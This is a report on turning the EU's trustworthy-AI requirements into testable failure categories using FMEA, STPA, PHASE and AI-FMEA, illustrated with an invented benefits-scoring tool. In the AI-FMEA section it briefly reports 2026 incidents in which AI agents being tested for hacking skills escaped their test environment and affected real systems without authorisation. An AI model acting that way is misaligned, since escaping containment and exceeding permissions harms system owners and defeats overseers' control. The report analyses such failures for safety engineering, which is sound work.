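# Turning trustworthy-AI requirements into testable failure categories

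## The seven requirements and how engineers describe failure

An expert group of the European Commission presented the non-binding *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. The guidelines list seven requirements for AI systems and the organisations that build and run them, from technical robustness to accountability. A requirement such as "transparency" is too broad to test as it stands. Reliability and safety engineers have an older and more exact vocabulary for describing how systems fail, which analysts can use to break a requirement down into observable failures. This vocabulary suits some requirements much better than others.

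### Who wrote the guidelines

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 to support its AI strategy. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) describes the group's 52 members as coming from academia, industry and civil society. The first draft of the group's ethics guidelines came out in December 2018 and drew more than 500 comments in an open consultation (European Commission, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, 2019). The Commission has since disbanded the group, according to *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Radclyffe and colleagues, 2023).

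According to the group, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical, and both technically and socially robust. The guidelines do not deal with lawfulness, so a system can follow them closely and still break the law. Ferrario (2026) notes in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that the preamble of the EU AI Act refers to the guidelines.

### From four principles to seven requirements

The requirements are based on four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means that people can find out how and why a system arrives at its outputs. These principles are too abstract to give an analyst anything to inspect, and the requirements are slightly more concrete. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) links human agency and oversight to autonomy, non-discrimination to fairness, transparency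 to explicability, and robustness, privacy and accountability to prevention of harm. The principles would therefore make poor headings for a failure analysis, since most technical failures would fall under prevention of harm.

The group divided each requirement into sub-requirements. The table lists them beside the corresponding failure families. A failure mode is a particular way a function or duty can fail, and a failure family is the group of failure modes that breach the same requirement.

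| Requirement | Sub-requirements in the 2019 guidelines | Failure family |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights; human agency; human oversight | Human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resilience to attack and security; fallback plan and general safety; accuracy; reliability and reproducibility | Robustness, and separately safety |
| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy and data protection; quality and integrity of data; access to data | Privacy |
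| Transparency | Traceability; explainability; communication | Transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoidance of unfair bias; accessibility and universal design; stakeholder participation | Fairness |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | Sustainable and environmentally friendly AI; social impact; society and democracy | Societal and environmental wellbeing |
| Accountability | Auditability; minimising and reporting negative impact; documenting trade-offs; ability to redress | Accountability |

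The guidelines combine robustness and safety in one requirement, but the two make better sense as separate families. Robustness concerns whether a system keeps performing when inputs or conditions change, while safety concerns whether its behaviour leads to harm. Borg and colleagues worked with a research prototype that brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian, and concluded that its main hazard was braking for a pedestrian who is not there while another car is close behind. Such a system could detect pedestrians equally well in rain and sunshine and still be dangerous. They found the combined requirement so large that it unbalanced their assessment, and proposed splitting it into "accuracy and robustness" and "safety and security".

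Short lists of the requirements tend to omit societal and environmental wellbeing. A common one consists of robustness, safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, accountability and human oversight. It has seven entries, like the full set, but only because it counts robustness and safety separately. Kowald and colleagues work with six requirements and treat wellbeing as an overarching concern that underpins them. Borg and colleagues judged every question about wellbeing inapplicable to a supplier of driver-assistance systems, whose effect on society is marginal and indirect. That is a fair judgement about one supplier, which can hardly be held responsible for the future of truck driving. But if every supplier in the chain makes the same judgement, nobody looks for failures that harm society or the environment, even though they still occur.

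### The assessment list

The third chapter of the guidelines contained a trial list of questions for checking a system against the requirements. The Commission piloted it from 26 June to 1 December 2019, with fifty in-depth interviews at selected companies and two public questionnaires. In July 2020 the High-Level Expert Group on AI published the final version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. The group had moved fundamental rights into a separate impact assessment, to be completed before the list. It had also merged the four headings under accountability into two, auditability and risk management, and added a heading for work and skills.

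Borg and colleagues numbered the questions themselves and counted 69 main ones, of which 21 concern robustness and safety and only 5 concern transparency. Most begin with "Did you" or "Could the AI system". They cover matters such as whether the team trained the people who oversee the system, and whether it ensured there was a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation. Teams answer for themselves, and the High-Level Expert Group on AI states that it does not guarantee that a system assessed this way meets the requirements.

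Questions of this kind draw attention to a gap but describe it poorly. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* reports the result of using ALTAI's web version, which turns a team's answers into a score for each requirement. The system scored lower on human agency and societal wellbeing than on the other requirements, but the tool generated no recommendations for either. A "yes" can be just as uninformative. A team may truthfully report that it has a stop procedure even if the operator lacks the authority to use it, or if the stop takes effect only after the letters have gone out. Both situations are failure modes that an analyst can look for.

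### Fault, error, failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the standard terms from fault to failure mode. The paper grew out of work that began with a joint committee of computing societies in 1980. The remaining terms belong to safety analysis, which includes methods such as FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis), used to trace the effects of failures, and STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), which starts from losses.

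| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Fault | The established or supposed cause of an error |
| Error | The part of a system's state that may lead to a failure |
| Failure | An event or state in which a system, or the arrangement around it, does not do what was required of it |
| Failure mode | A particular way in which a function or duty can fail |
| Effect | What a failure does to the people, components or organisations that depend on the system |
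| Hazard | A state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions |
| Harm | Injury or damage to people, their property or their surroundings |
| Loss | Damage to something a stakeholder values, including things other than life and property |

This report defines failure slightly more broadly than Avižienis and colleagues, for whom a failure is always an event, the moment when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. The report also counts standing conditions as failures, because they can breach several of the seven requirements. For example, an office that offers no way to appeal is failing a duty even on a day when nobody tries to appeal.

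In an invented example, a city uses a software tool to flag benefit applications for a caseworker to check. Old paper forms carry the code 9999 where an applicant has not stated the rent, and the programmer who wrote the import routine forgot to convert that code into a blank. This omission is the fault, and it stays dormant as long as all applications come through the online form, which does not accept an empty rent field.

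Then a paper form arrives, and the routine stores a monthly rent of 9,999 euros. That stored figure is the error. It has not affected anyone yet, and a simple range check would catch it here; Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the outside of a system. Without the check, the false rent feeds into a risk score, the score crosses a threshold, and the tool flags the application, which has nothing wrong with it. This is the failure, and its mode is the flagging of a correct application. The taxonomy classes it as a content failure, because the information is wrong and not merely late, and as an unsignalled one, because no warning comes with it.

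The effect is that the office holds back the payment until a caseworker has looked at the file. The tool's failure is now a fault in the office's larger process, so the chain starts again one level up. An eligible household with its payment on hold and no date for a decision is in a hazardous state. Whether harm follows depends on factors the software doesn't affect, such as whether the household has savings to live on while it waits. Without savings, it may miss the rent and face eviction. The losses can include the home, as well as the caseworker's time and the household's confidence in the office, which would not appear in any accident report.

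An analyst who knows which link is in question knows where to look. Code review can find the missing conversion, and comparing flags with checked files can find the wrong flag, but neither method will find the eviction.

### When there is no agreed function

That whole chain depends on the idea of correct service, which is service that implements the system's function, meaning what the system is intended to do. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against the function rather than the written specification, because a system can comply with its specification and still be unacceptable to its users. They accept that failures, defined this way, "can be subjective and disputable". They also distinguish a single failure from a dependability failure, which occurs when failures are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable.

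Engineers usually decide by contract how much failure is acceptable. The specification for AAS, a planned replacement for ageing American air traffic control systems, at first allowed a complete outage of 3 seconds a year. A new contract in 1994 raised the limit a hundredfold, to 5 minutes, but still defined it as time without service.

This arrangement already fits machine learning poorly. Kuwajima and Ishikawa (2019), in *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, tried to apply an international standard for software quality to trained models. One of the standard's measures compares the number of missing functions with the number specified, but a trained model has no list of specified functions, only a data set and one large, fuzzy task. They propose having domain experts split the data into meaningful cases, such as a type of pedestrian in a type of weather,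 and assessing each case as a separate function. This takes work, but a developer and a customer can plausibly agree on the split.

Fairness poses a harder problem. Suppose the invented city tool handles 10,000 applications a year, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. A material error, in the everyday sense of a mistake on the form that matters to the claim, appears in 800 of group A's applications and 400 of group B's. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of the applications with such an error and 10% of those without. It therefore raises 1,600 flags, and 880 of them are wrong even if the tool has no bug. Whether 880 is too many is an ordinary question of where to set a limit.

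Whether the tool is fair is a different sort of question. It wrongly flags correct applications at the same 10% rate in both groups. It also flags 15% of all applications from group A and 20% of those from group B. One councillor may see equal treatment in the equal rates of wrong flags, and another may see a burden that falls more heavily on group B. The tool's function, finding applications worth checking, does not decide between them. **An engineering failure presupposes an agreed function, whereas fairness is a condition on how a system pursues its function, and people may agree neither on how to measure it nor on where the limit lies.**

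ALTAI leaves the definition of fairness open. The High-Level Expert Group on AI asks teams whether they considered other definitions before choosing theirs and whether they consulted the affected communities. ALTAI's glossary entry on fairness lists equity, impartiality, egalitarianism, non-discrimination and justice, and includes a procedural side, the ability to seek relief when one's rights are violated. Borg and colleagues consider it a major shortcoming that ALTAI asks for a definition without proposing one.

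Safety is not a function either, but engineers define it negatively, as the absence of unacceptable risk, and test for it. The fictional car supplier in the study by Borg and colleagues copies this form and defines fairness as the absence of "unwanted bias" that systematically favours privileged groups. The parallel is only partial, because the car industry has a standard that breaks risk down into severity, exposure and the driver's ability to keep control, so "unacceptable" means roughly the same to a supplier and its customer. No comparable standard defines "unwanted". On this view, the obstacle is mostly the lack of an agreement on what counts as unwanted, and such an agreement could be reached, at least for one tool in one city.

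Ferrario offers a way to write down such an agreement. He characterises an AI system partly by its intended function and partly by a "trustworthiness profile", a set of requirements that determine when the system counts as functioning appropriately in its context. A breach of the profile can then count as a failure, just as a crash does. Someone still has to write the profile, and two cities could write different ones for the same software.

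Kuwajima and Ishikawa set aside redress, the reporting of negative impact and the documentation of trade-offs because these requirements concern what an organisation does, not the quality of a product. Yet a household that cannot contest a flag has still experienced a failure, even if the flag was right, and testing the tool alone would not reveal it. The dependability vocabulary can describe such a failure, since Avižienis and colleagues intend it to apply also to systems that include the people and organisations around a computer. The analyst has to define the system broadly enough to include the office as well as the software.

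## Defining the system and choosing a failure analysis method

An analyst first decides how much to count as the system: the model alone, the product around it, the workflow in which people use it, or the institution responsible for it. The analyst then chooses a method. The invented city tool shows how much each choice affects the analysis.

### The invented benefits tool

A software company developed the tool, and the city's benefits office uses it. Applicants fill in an online form or send a paper one, and an import routine turns their answers into data. A trained model then scores each application from 0 to 100 on how likely it is to contain a material error. The benefits manager sets a threshold, and the tool flags every application that scores above it. Under the office's rules, a flag stops the payment. The office writes to the applicant, and a caseworker compares the form with the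 applicant's documents, then either releases the payment or corrects the claim.

The caseworkers find an error in 720 of the year's 1,600 flagged applications. A further 480 applications with errors go through without a flag.

| Boundary | What it adds | A failure that now comes into view |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained model and its scores | The model scores correct applications too high |
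| Product | Import routine, threshold, caseworker's screen | The routine reads the code 9999 as a rent |
| Workflow | Caseworkers, manager, applicants, letters, held payments | A household waits for weeks because nobody has opened its file |
| Institution | City council, supplier's contract, appeals | Nobody has the power to overturn a decision |

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) calls a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst" and advises including the parts over which the designers have some control. In its example, the engineers of a nuclear power station can prevent a release of radioactive material but can't control the wind direction. For the benefits tool, this rule puts the held payment inside the system boundary and the household's savings outside it. The loss may still occur outside the boundary, as when a family misses its rent because a payment was held.

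Different analysts would draw different boundaries under this rule, though. The supplier controls the model and the import routine, while the city controls the threshold, the letters and the staffing. If each analyses only what it controls, neither may notice that a new version of the model produces more flags than the office can check. The examples below therefore draw the boundary around the workflow, including the supplier's updates and the applicants' dealings with the office. They extend it to the council where its decisions on money or staff matter.

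### FMEA: starting from a function

FMEA goes back to a US military procedure of 1949, and Ford brought it into the car industry in the 1970s, according to CSIRO's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a guide from Australia's national science agency. It works from the bottom up, from single parts or steps to their consequences. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, divide it into six steps:

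1. List the functions of a component, or the steps of a process.
2. Identify the failure modes of each one.
3. Describe the effect of each failure mode and rate its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and rate how often it is likely to occur, again from 1 to 10.
5. Identify the existing controls and rate detection from 1, for a failure they will almost certainly catch, to 10, for one they will not.
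6. Multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number, and recommend actions, starting with the highest numbers.

For the second step, the same study sorts failure modes into a few types, which work well as prompts for finding failures. For the function "flag applications with a material error", the tool could raise no flags (loss), miss 480 faulty applications (partial), also flag 880 correct ones (exceeding), or flag people for leaving a field blank on paper (unintended). The last failure traces back to the import routine, which makes a convenient first row. All the ratings in that row are invented.

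| Part of the row | Entry for the benefits tool | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Import the rent from a paper form | |
| Failure mode | The routine stores the code for a missing rent as 9,999 euros | |
| Effect | The tool flags a correct application and the payment stops | Severity 7 |
| Cause | The programmer forgot to convert the code into a blank | Occurrence 4 |
| Current control | The manager looks at the total number of flags each month | Detection 8 |
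| Risk priority number | 7 × 4 × 8 | 224 |
| Recommended action | Add a range check that stops such a form before scoring | |

A few extra flags are hard to notice in a monthly total, so the detection rating is high. The range check might lower that rating to 2 and the risk priority number to 56.

Analysts sometimes reverse the detection scale. *Severity, Occurrence, and Detection Criteria for Design FMEA*, a standard scoring table, gives a 10 when the control cannot detect the problem or no control exists. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) instead orders the scale from least to most likely to be detected, while the 2023 study uses the correct direction. On the reversed scale, the row above scores 7 × 4 × 3 = 84 before the range check and 7 × 4 × 9 = 252 after it, so the check appears to triple the risk even though it makes the problem easier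 to detect.

The severity rating depends on whose harm it measures. A stopped payment might be a 7 for the household and a 2 for the office. *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, a scoring guide for process FMEA, tells a team to average ratings that lie in adjacent categories and to reach full consensus on wider gaps. This settles disagreements within the team, but the team doesn't include the household. The product of the ratings also has weaknesses as a way to rank failures, so the written description in each row is more useful than its number.

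### STPA: starting from a loss

STPA is a four-step method based on theory that Leveson developed in the early 2000s. The theory treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organisations, because an accident can happen even when every part works as specified. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists flawed assumptions, missing requirements, human confusion, interactions between systems and faulty software among the causes that an analyst can find with STPA.

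To **define the purpose** of the analysis, the analyst asks the stakeholders what they value and turns each answer into a loss. For the benefits tool, the losses could be a household's home or income (L1), public money (L2) and applicants' confidence in the office (L3). The analyst then identifies hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst case. One hazard is "an eligible household's payment is on hold with no date for a decision" (H1, leading to L1 and L3). Leveson and Thomas warn against naming components in a hazard, so "the tool flags the wrong people" counts as a possible cause of a hazard. Inverting H1 gives the constraint that the office must decide on every held payment by a stated date.

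The analyst **models the control structure** by mapping who or what can direct whom, and what information comes back. Leveson and Thomas derive the necessary feedback from each controller's responsibilities. For example, an aircraft's brake controller that must respond to a skid needs the wheel speeds to detect it. A benefits manager who must keep waiting times short needs to know how long people are waiting.

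| Controller | Control action | What it acts on | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| City council | Sets budget and staffing | Benefits office | Yearly report |
| Benefits manager | Sets the threshold | Tool | Monthly number of flags |
| Tool | Raises a flag, which stops the payment | Claim | None |
| Caseworker | Releases the payment or corrects the claim | Claim | Applicant's documents and replies |

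Even this small table shows two gaps. The manager sees how many flags the tool raises but not how long payments stay on hold, and nobody feeds the results of the checks back into the tool.

**Identify unsafe control actions.** A control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller does not take it, takes it when it leads to a hazard, takes it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or stops too soon. For example, the manager might leave the threshold unchanged after the supplier updates the model, set it so low that caseworkers cannot keep up, raise it only after a queue has formed, or forget to raise it again after a short campaign against errors.

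**Find loss scenarios.** For each unsafe control action, the analyst works out why it might happen, and also why a safe action might have no effect. One complete row looks like this:

| Part of the row | Entry for the benefits tool |
|---|---|
| Controller | Benefits manager |
| Type | Takes the action when it leads to a hazard |
| Control action | Sets the threshold |
| Context | The tool raises 1,600 flags a year and the caseworkers can check 1,500 files |
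| Hazard | H1, payment on hold with no date for a decision |
| Loss scenario: wrong mental model | The manager believes that a lower threshold only means catching more errors |
| Loss scenario: missing feedback | The monthly report leaves out the length of the queue |

In this row, the tool flags exactly the applications it should at that threshold, and the caseworkers review files at their normal pace of six a day, 250 days a year. Although nothing has broken, the queue grows by 100 files a year. After three years it contains 300 files, and a newly flagged household waits ten weeks for anyone to open its file. More than half of the households in the queue have made no error. An analyst who tested only the model would miss this problem, because the model's accuracy would not have changed over those three years.

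### What happened when researchers tried them on AI

Most of the evidence that these methods help with social and ethical failures comes from one group of researchers. For their 2022 study, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies who assess machine learning systems for such risks. They spent about five minutes introducing each method with an example from outside AI (a car tyre for FMEA, a surgical technique for STPA) and about ten minutes discussing it. The participants, few of them engineers, agreed strongly that both methods would bring needed structure to their work.

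They said that FMEA offers no systematic way to think about how people interact with a system. They also wanted it to specify who suffers an effect, and were unsure how far to protect the company's interests as opposed to those of users or society. They liked that STPA starts from stakeholders and losses, but expected it to need more training and more cooperation between teams. One ethicist warned that a diagram of control and feedback represents social relations crudely. A product manager called both methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at".

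These were first impressions from people without a background in safety engineering, and the interviews left too little time for proper feedback on STPA's last step. The interviews are good evidence that practitioners find the methods plausible and that companies would struggle to adopt them, but it would take a trial to show whether the methods find failures that others miss.

The 2023 study was a small trial of this kind. Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to models that generate images from text, at three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters in a product, and use by an artist. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with 8 developers and evaluators. They followed the standard procedures without adapting them to ethical questions, and the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis.

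| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing | 22 | 22 |
| Product integration | 14 | 16 |
| Use by an artist | 11 | 9 |

In data processing, 12 of the 22 failure modes had clear social or ethical implications. In one, the filter that removes non-English text may also discard new English words, or words that only certain social groups use, so the finished model serves artists from those groups less well. An analyst could find this failure without looking inside the model, by asking how each filtering step might go wrong.

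Using STPA, the researchers found the same problem, as well as failures between teams. In one of the 22 unsafe control actions, the team responsible for ethical requirements passes them on too late for the product team to build the necessary filters. The FMEA, which covered only the six filtering steps, contained nothing similar.

That difference depended on which steps the researchers listed for the FMEA. If they had included "receive the filtering requirements", late arrival would have been an obvious failure mode. FMEA can handle work done by people, and CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, applies it that way in its *Guidance for Performing Failure Mode and Effects Analysis with Performance Improvement Projects*. In this guide for nursing homes, the staff who carry out a process describe what goes wrong in it. STPA gave the researchers a reason to include the other team in the first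 place.

The matching totals of 22 mean little. The researchers call their analyses illustrative proofs of concept, not a comprehensive account of the risks. They brainstormed unsafe control actions for only four of the six control actions in their diagram, and the same person led both analyses, so ideas could carry over from one to the other. No one checked how many of the listed failures later occurred. The study shows that unmodified engineering methods can find social and ethical failures, but it doesn't measure how many they miss.

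### PHASE: adapting STPA to AI

The same group later developed a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). In *From Silos to Systems* (2024, revised 2026), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon derive it from three cases: a model in the Netherlands that warns of sepsis in premature infants, a Canadian project to adjust insulin doses by reinforcement learning, and the use of image generators for storyboards. PHASE keeps STPA's four steps and adapts each one.

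| STPA step | What PHASE adapts | Example from the benefits tool |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Considers performance-related and sociotechnical losses beside injury and damage; draws boundaries around processes of development and use, not around the model | Applicants' privacy counts as a possible loss, and the supplier's data preparation gets a boundary of its own |
| Control structure | Allows a component to be a controller in one setting and a controlled process in another | A flag is advice if a caseworker may ignore it and a command if the rules stop the payment |
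| Unsafe control actions | Looks for malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and failures of coordination | The supplier updates the model without telling the manager |
| Loss scenarios | Adds changes through retraining, updates or wider use that outpace the safeguards | Scores rise after retraining while the threshold stays at its old value |

The broader range of losses is the smallest of these changes, since Leveson and Thomas already include any loss that a stakeholder finds unacceptable. The changing roles matter more. In the sepsis case, the warning system nominally supports the physician's decision, but if the hospital makes its use mandatory, the system constrains the physician and belongs higher in the diagram. An analyst who drew the roles only once, from the product description, would miss this change.

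In the sepsis case, the wider boundary also covers failures that a test of the model alone could miss. The model could have acceptable accuracy, but a clinician who trusts it too much or misreads its alarm could still make the wrong diagnosis. Rismani and colleagues trace such a misdiagnosis to the training data, the model, the clinician's understanding of the alarm, or several of these at once. Their reasoning has not been tested against a real misdiagnosis, because the hospital was running the model only in the background for research.

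PHASE includes a worked example that resembles the benefits tool, in which American courts use COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In one unsafe control action, the judge enters incorrect information, and one of the loss scenarios is that the platform returns a score without feedback on the quality of the input. The same could happen when a caseworker mistypes an income.

PHASE also inherits STPA's weaknesses. Arrows for control and feedback cannot easily represent people who decide something together. The results depend on the analyst's values, and the analyst can choose to leave social factors out. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts, chosen for their differences, work separately and compare their lists. For the benefits tool, a caseworker and a welfare adviser would be a good pair.

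### AI-FMEA: four levels of failure

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (September 2026) present AI-FMEA, an adaptation of FMEA that sorts AI failures into four levels. They developed it with AI agents in mind, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Their example is a series of incidents in 2026 in which agents being tested for hacking skills escaped the test environment.

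| Level | What fails | In the hacking tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | Model, data, retrieval or infrastructure | An agent discovers a way out of the test network |
| 2. Operational loop | The sequence of acting, checking and stopping | It continues beyond the intended limits |
| 3. Agentic conduct | Compliance with permissions, privacy, honesty or oversight | It affects real systems without authorisation |
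| 4. Network and governance | Connections among agents, incentives, oversight | Oversight of the test environment proves too weak |

One incident can involve all four levels, so the analyst uses them to look for further causes rather than to pick a single label. The levels also help when no part seems to have failed. For example, Pan and colleagues describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

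Their summary table gives each failure mode a level, typical causes, detectable signs and engineering controls, but no ratings from 1 to 10. For the benefits tool, the most useful entry is drift, where new users or policies make the old data a poor guide. For instance, if the city changes its housing rules, the model may start to flag rents that are now normal. The recommended controls are to monitor for drift, re-evaluate the affected cases and route doubtful ones conservatively.

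The fourth level covers less than its name suggests. Only two entries belong to it alone, and both concern groups of AI agents that lose information or reinforce each other's errors. Two more, on hostile content and on escapes from test environments, also belong to lower levels. None of the twelve failure modes in the table is about unequal treatment or a person's inability to contest a decision. AI-FMEA therefore works well for robustness, safety and some privacy failures, but it would be a poor basis for the whole set of requirements.

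### Choosing a method

FMEA suits a familiar process whose steps people can list, such as importing forms or sending letters. The team that runs the process can do the analysis, and it produces a table that a tester can work through. STPA suits failures that arise between people, teams and machines, so it is the better starting point for human oversight and accountability. It needs someone who understands the whole system. Rismani and colleagues recommend starting STPA earlier than FMEA, because it is often harder to change how parts of a system interact than to change a single part. CSIRO considers FMEA easy to use but unable to detect complex, system-level ethical failures.

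For the benefits tool, it makes sense to begin with STPA on the workflow before the city signs the contract, then do an FMEA on the steps that turn out to matter. The city would need the middle two levels of the AI-FMEA if it later let the tool write to applicants or request documents on its own. Variants for fairness include FMEA-AI and Fairness Hazard Analysis.

General-purpose models are hard to analyse with either method. FMEA requires a list of functions, but no list is complete for a model that can summarise a file, draft a letter or answer legal questions. Taking the model apart doesn't help, because its functions are spread across its internal representations without clear boundaries, as a researcher told Rismani and colleagues in the interviews. STPA is difficult from the first step because the same model might be part of a benefits office, a school and a hospital, each with its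 own losses and its own people in control.

The workable approach is to analyse one use at a time. For image generators, Rismani and colleagues found "use of the demo" too vague as a boundary, so they chose the making and sharing of a particular storyboard. With that boundary, the analyst can identify who controls each part of the process, including the prompts, the filters and the decision to publish. A city that uses a general-purpose model to summarise benefit files could limit its analysis to that use. But the analysis would not cover a caseworker who starts asking the model whether an applicant seems honest, and the model's developer could not reuse the analysis for other customers.

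Neither FMEA nor STPA can show whether a system should exist. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that infers people's gender. FMEA or STPA might make it slightly safer, but would not answer the objection to automating such a judgement at all. STPA can record that objection as a loss, such as a loss of dignity, because it allows any loss that stakeholders care about, but it can't treat the system's normal operation as a hazard. Leveson and Thomas exclude any state that a system must be in to do its job, so "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard. If a city uses a tool to score benefit applicants by suspicion, the scoring is the tool's normal operation, so it can't be a hazard either. The city council has to weigh the objection to the scoring itself and compare the tool with alternatives such as random checks or a simpler form for applicants that produces fewer errors.

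## Writing a failure statement that can be tested

Both FMEA and STPA produce descriptions of what can go wrong, such as "payment on hold with no date for a decision". A tester can't do much with that description yet because it lacks a limit in days, a record to check and someone to decide whether a particular wait is too long. A failure statement adds these details in a sentence that specifies who is affected, the conditions, the behaviour and the limit it exceeds, the evidence that shows the failure, and who judges it.

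### From a value to a failure statement

An analyst can write one in four steps:

1. Name the value at stake. For a held payment, it is the household's security of income.
2. Turn the value into a norm, which tells somebody what to do or avoid. For example, the office must not stop a payment for longer than it needs to check the form.
3. Choose an observable criterion with a limit. For example, no more than 15 working days pass between the flag and the decision.
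4. Describe a breach of the criterion, and add the evidence and the judge.

Each step requires a choice that the previous step doesn't settle. Security of income could also support a stricter norm, that the office keeps paying while it checks, and the norm chosen here would also fit a limit of 10 or 30 days. If the analyst writes down the reason for each choice, someone who disagrees can point to the step they reject. It also helps to read the steps backwards, because asking "why 15 days?" should lead to the time a check takes, and from there to the household's income. The monthly number of flags can't be traced back to any particular value in this way, and was probably included in the manager's report because it was easy to count.

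Schmitz, Akila and colleagues take a similar approach in *The why and how of trustworthy AI* (2022). They first ask which dimensions, such as privacy or fairness, could involve serious damage in the application. They then divide those dimensions into smaller risk areas, set targets that describe when a remaining risk is acceptable, and translate the targets into criteria, preferably numerical ones. In their credit-scoring example, fairness matters because a refusal affects people's finances, and anti-discrimination law helps identify the groups to compare.

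The last step of the procedure is unresolved because researchers had proposed more than 20 fairness metrics, but no official body had said which to use for a given application or what values to accept. Schmitz and colleagues suggest defining classes of similar applications and agreeing on criteria for each class, as IT security already does. Until someone does this, analysts can use the procedure to identify where they need to choose, but they must make the choice themselves.

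The four steps also don't show whose values to start from. *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski, 2025) proposes linking every written requirement to a concern and the stakeholders behind it. The framework would combine an existing catalogue of 60 concerns that arise in machine learning projects with existing document templates for software requirements. In the paper's example, a team building a hiring platform identifies explainability as a concern and writes, "Each model decision must be accompanied by a plain-language explanation."

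Anyone who later questions that sentence could trace it back to the people who wanted it. However, the proposal is a short vision paper without a trial, and some of its sample entries are too vague to test. One requires the system to comply with the EU AI Act, which only refers the tester back to the law. Another requires performance when inputs change, but doesn't specify the kind or amount of change. The example lists HR staff, data scientists, domain and legal experts, and regulators as stakeholders, but not job applicants.

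For the benefits tool, a bad failure statement would be "The tool delays payments unreasonably." A good one takes longer to read:

*The arrangement fails if any applicant whose payment the office stops after a flag, at any time of year, waits more than 15 working days for a decision, according to the dates in the case records and in the judgement of the city's ombudsman.*

The limit and the ombudsman are invented, like the rest of the example.

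| Part | Bad version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Not stated | Any applicant whose payment the office stops after a flag |
| Conditions | Not stated | Any time of year, including the weeks after a model update |
| Behaviour beyond a limit | "Delays payments unreasonably" | No decision within 15 working days |
| Evidence | Not stated | Dates of flag and decision, with open files counted up to the day of the test |
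| Judge | Not stated | The ombudsman, who does not report to the benefits manager |

The bad version also attributes an office delay to the tool. A tester using the good version would catch the growing queue from the STPA example, which gains 100 files a year. The caseworkers can check only 90 files in 15 working days, so the office starts to breach the limit after about eleven months.

Under this statement, a single late file is a failure. A city that can tolerate a few late files should write the acceptable share into the statement before the test, or people will argue about it once they have seen the result.

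### Outputs, duties and powers

The good version is about the office, although the analysis began with a piece of software. The 2019 guidelines don't specify whether the AI system or the organisation using it has to comply, and Schmitz and colleagues observe that many other statements on AI ethics don't either. A likely reason is that a single requirement often covers both. Under fairness, the guidelines recommend a mechanism for reporting bias, which only an organisation can set up. They also recommend monitoring fairness with metrics, which requires examining the particular application.Guidelines addressed only to systems or only to organisations would have had to leave out one of these recommendations.

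It is useful for a tester to ask whether a requirement concerns the system's outputs, a duty to follow a process, or a power that a person must have in practice.

| Subject | Example from the benefits tool | Test | Misleading result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | The tool flags no more than 10% of correct applications | Check a random sample of all applications | Good figures from a sample of flagged applications only |
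| Duty | The supplier warns the manager before updating the model | Compare the dates of updates and warnings | A warning on file that someone wrote afterwards |
| Power | An applicant can get a wrong decision reversed | Have people try it | No complaints |

Testing **outputs** means comparing them with the truth. The office checks only flagged applications. Its records show that 880 of the 1,600 flags were wrong, but not what share of correct applications the tool flags, because nobody knows how many unflagged applications are correct. To find that out, the caseworkers would have to check some unflagged ones too.

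**Duties** need an inspection of records, and a breach counts as a failure even if it does no harm. A supplier that gives no warning of a new model has failed in its duty even if the model works perfectly. Sending every warning on time also does not show that the model is good. Similarly, Schmitz and colleagues recommend certifying AI management systems (an organisation's policies, roles and reviews for handling AI), but do not consider a certificate sufficient evidence that any particular application is trustworthy.

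Powers, such as the power to appeal a decision, are the easiest to confuse with paperwork. Suppose the office has an appeal form and receives no appeals in a year. The applicants may be satisfied, but they may also have never received the form, been unable to get their documents before the deadline, or heard that the appeals officer can't release a payment. To tell these apart, a tester could give volunteers invented cases that contain a known mistake and count how many get the decision reversed and the money paid.

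One requirement may need all three tests. The hiring platform, for example, must explain its decisions in plain language. The test of duty is whether it sends an explanation with every decision. The test of outputs is whether the explanation gives the real reasons, and the test of power is whether a rejected applicant can do anything with it.

### When a measure passes and the value is breached

Waiting time is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of a value that cannot be measured directly. Social scientists use the term **construct validity** for how well a measure captures what it stands for. A system can score well on a proxy with poor construct validity while people suffer the harm the requirement was meant to prevent.

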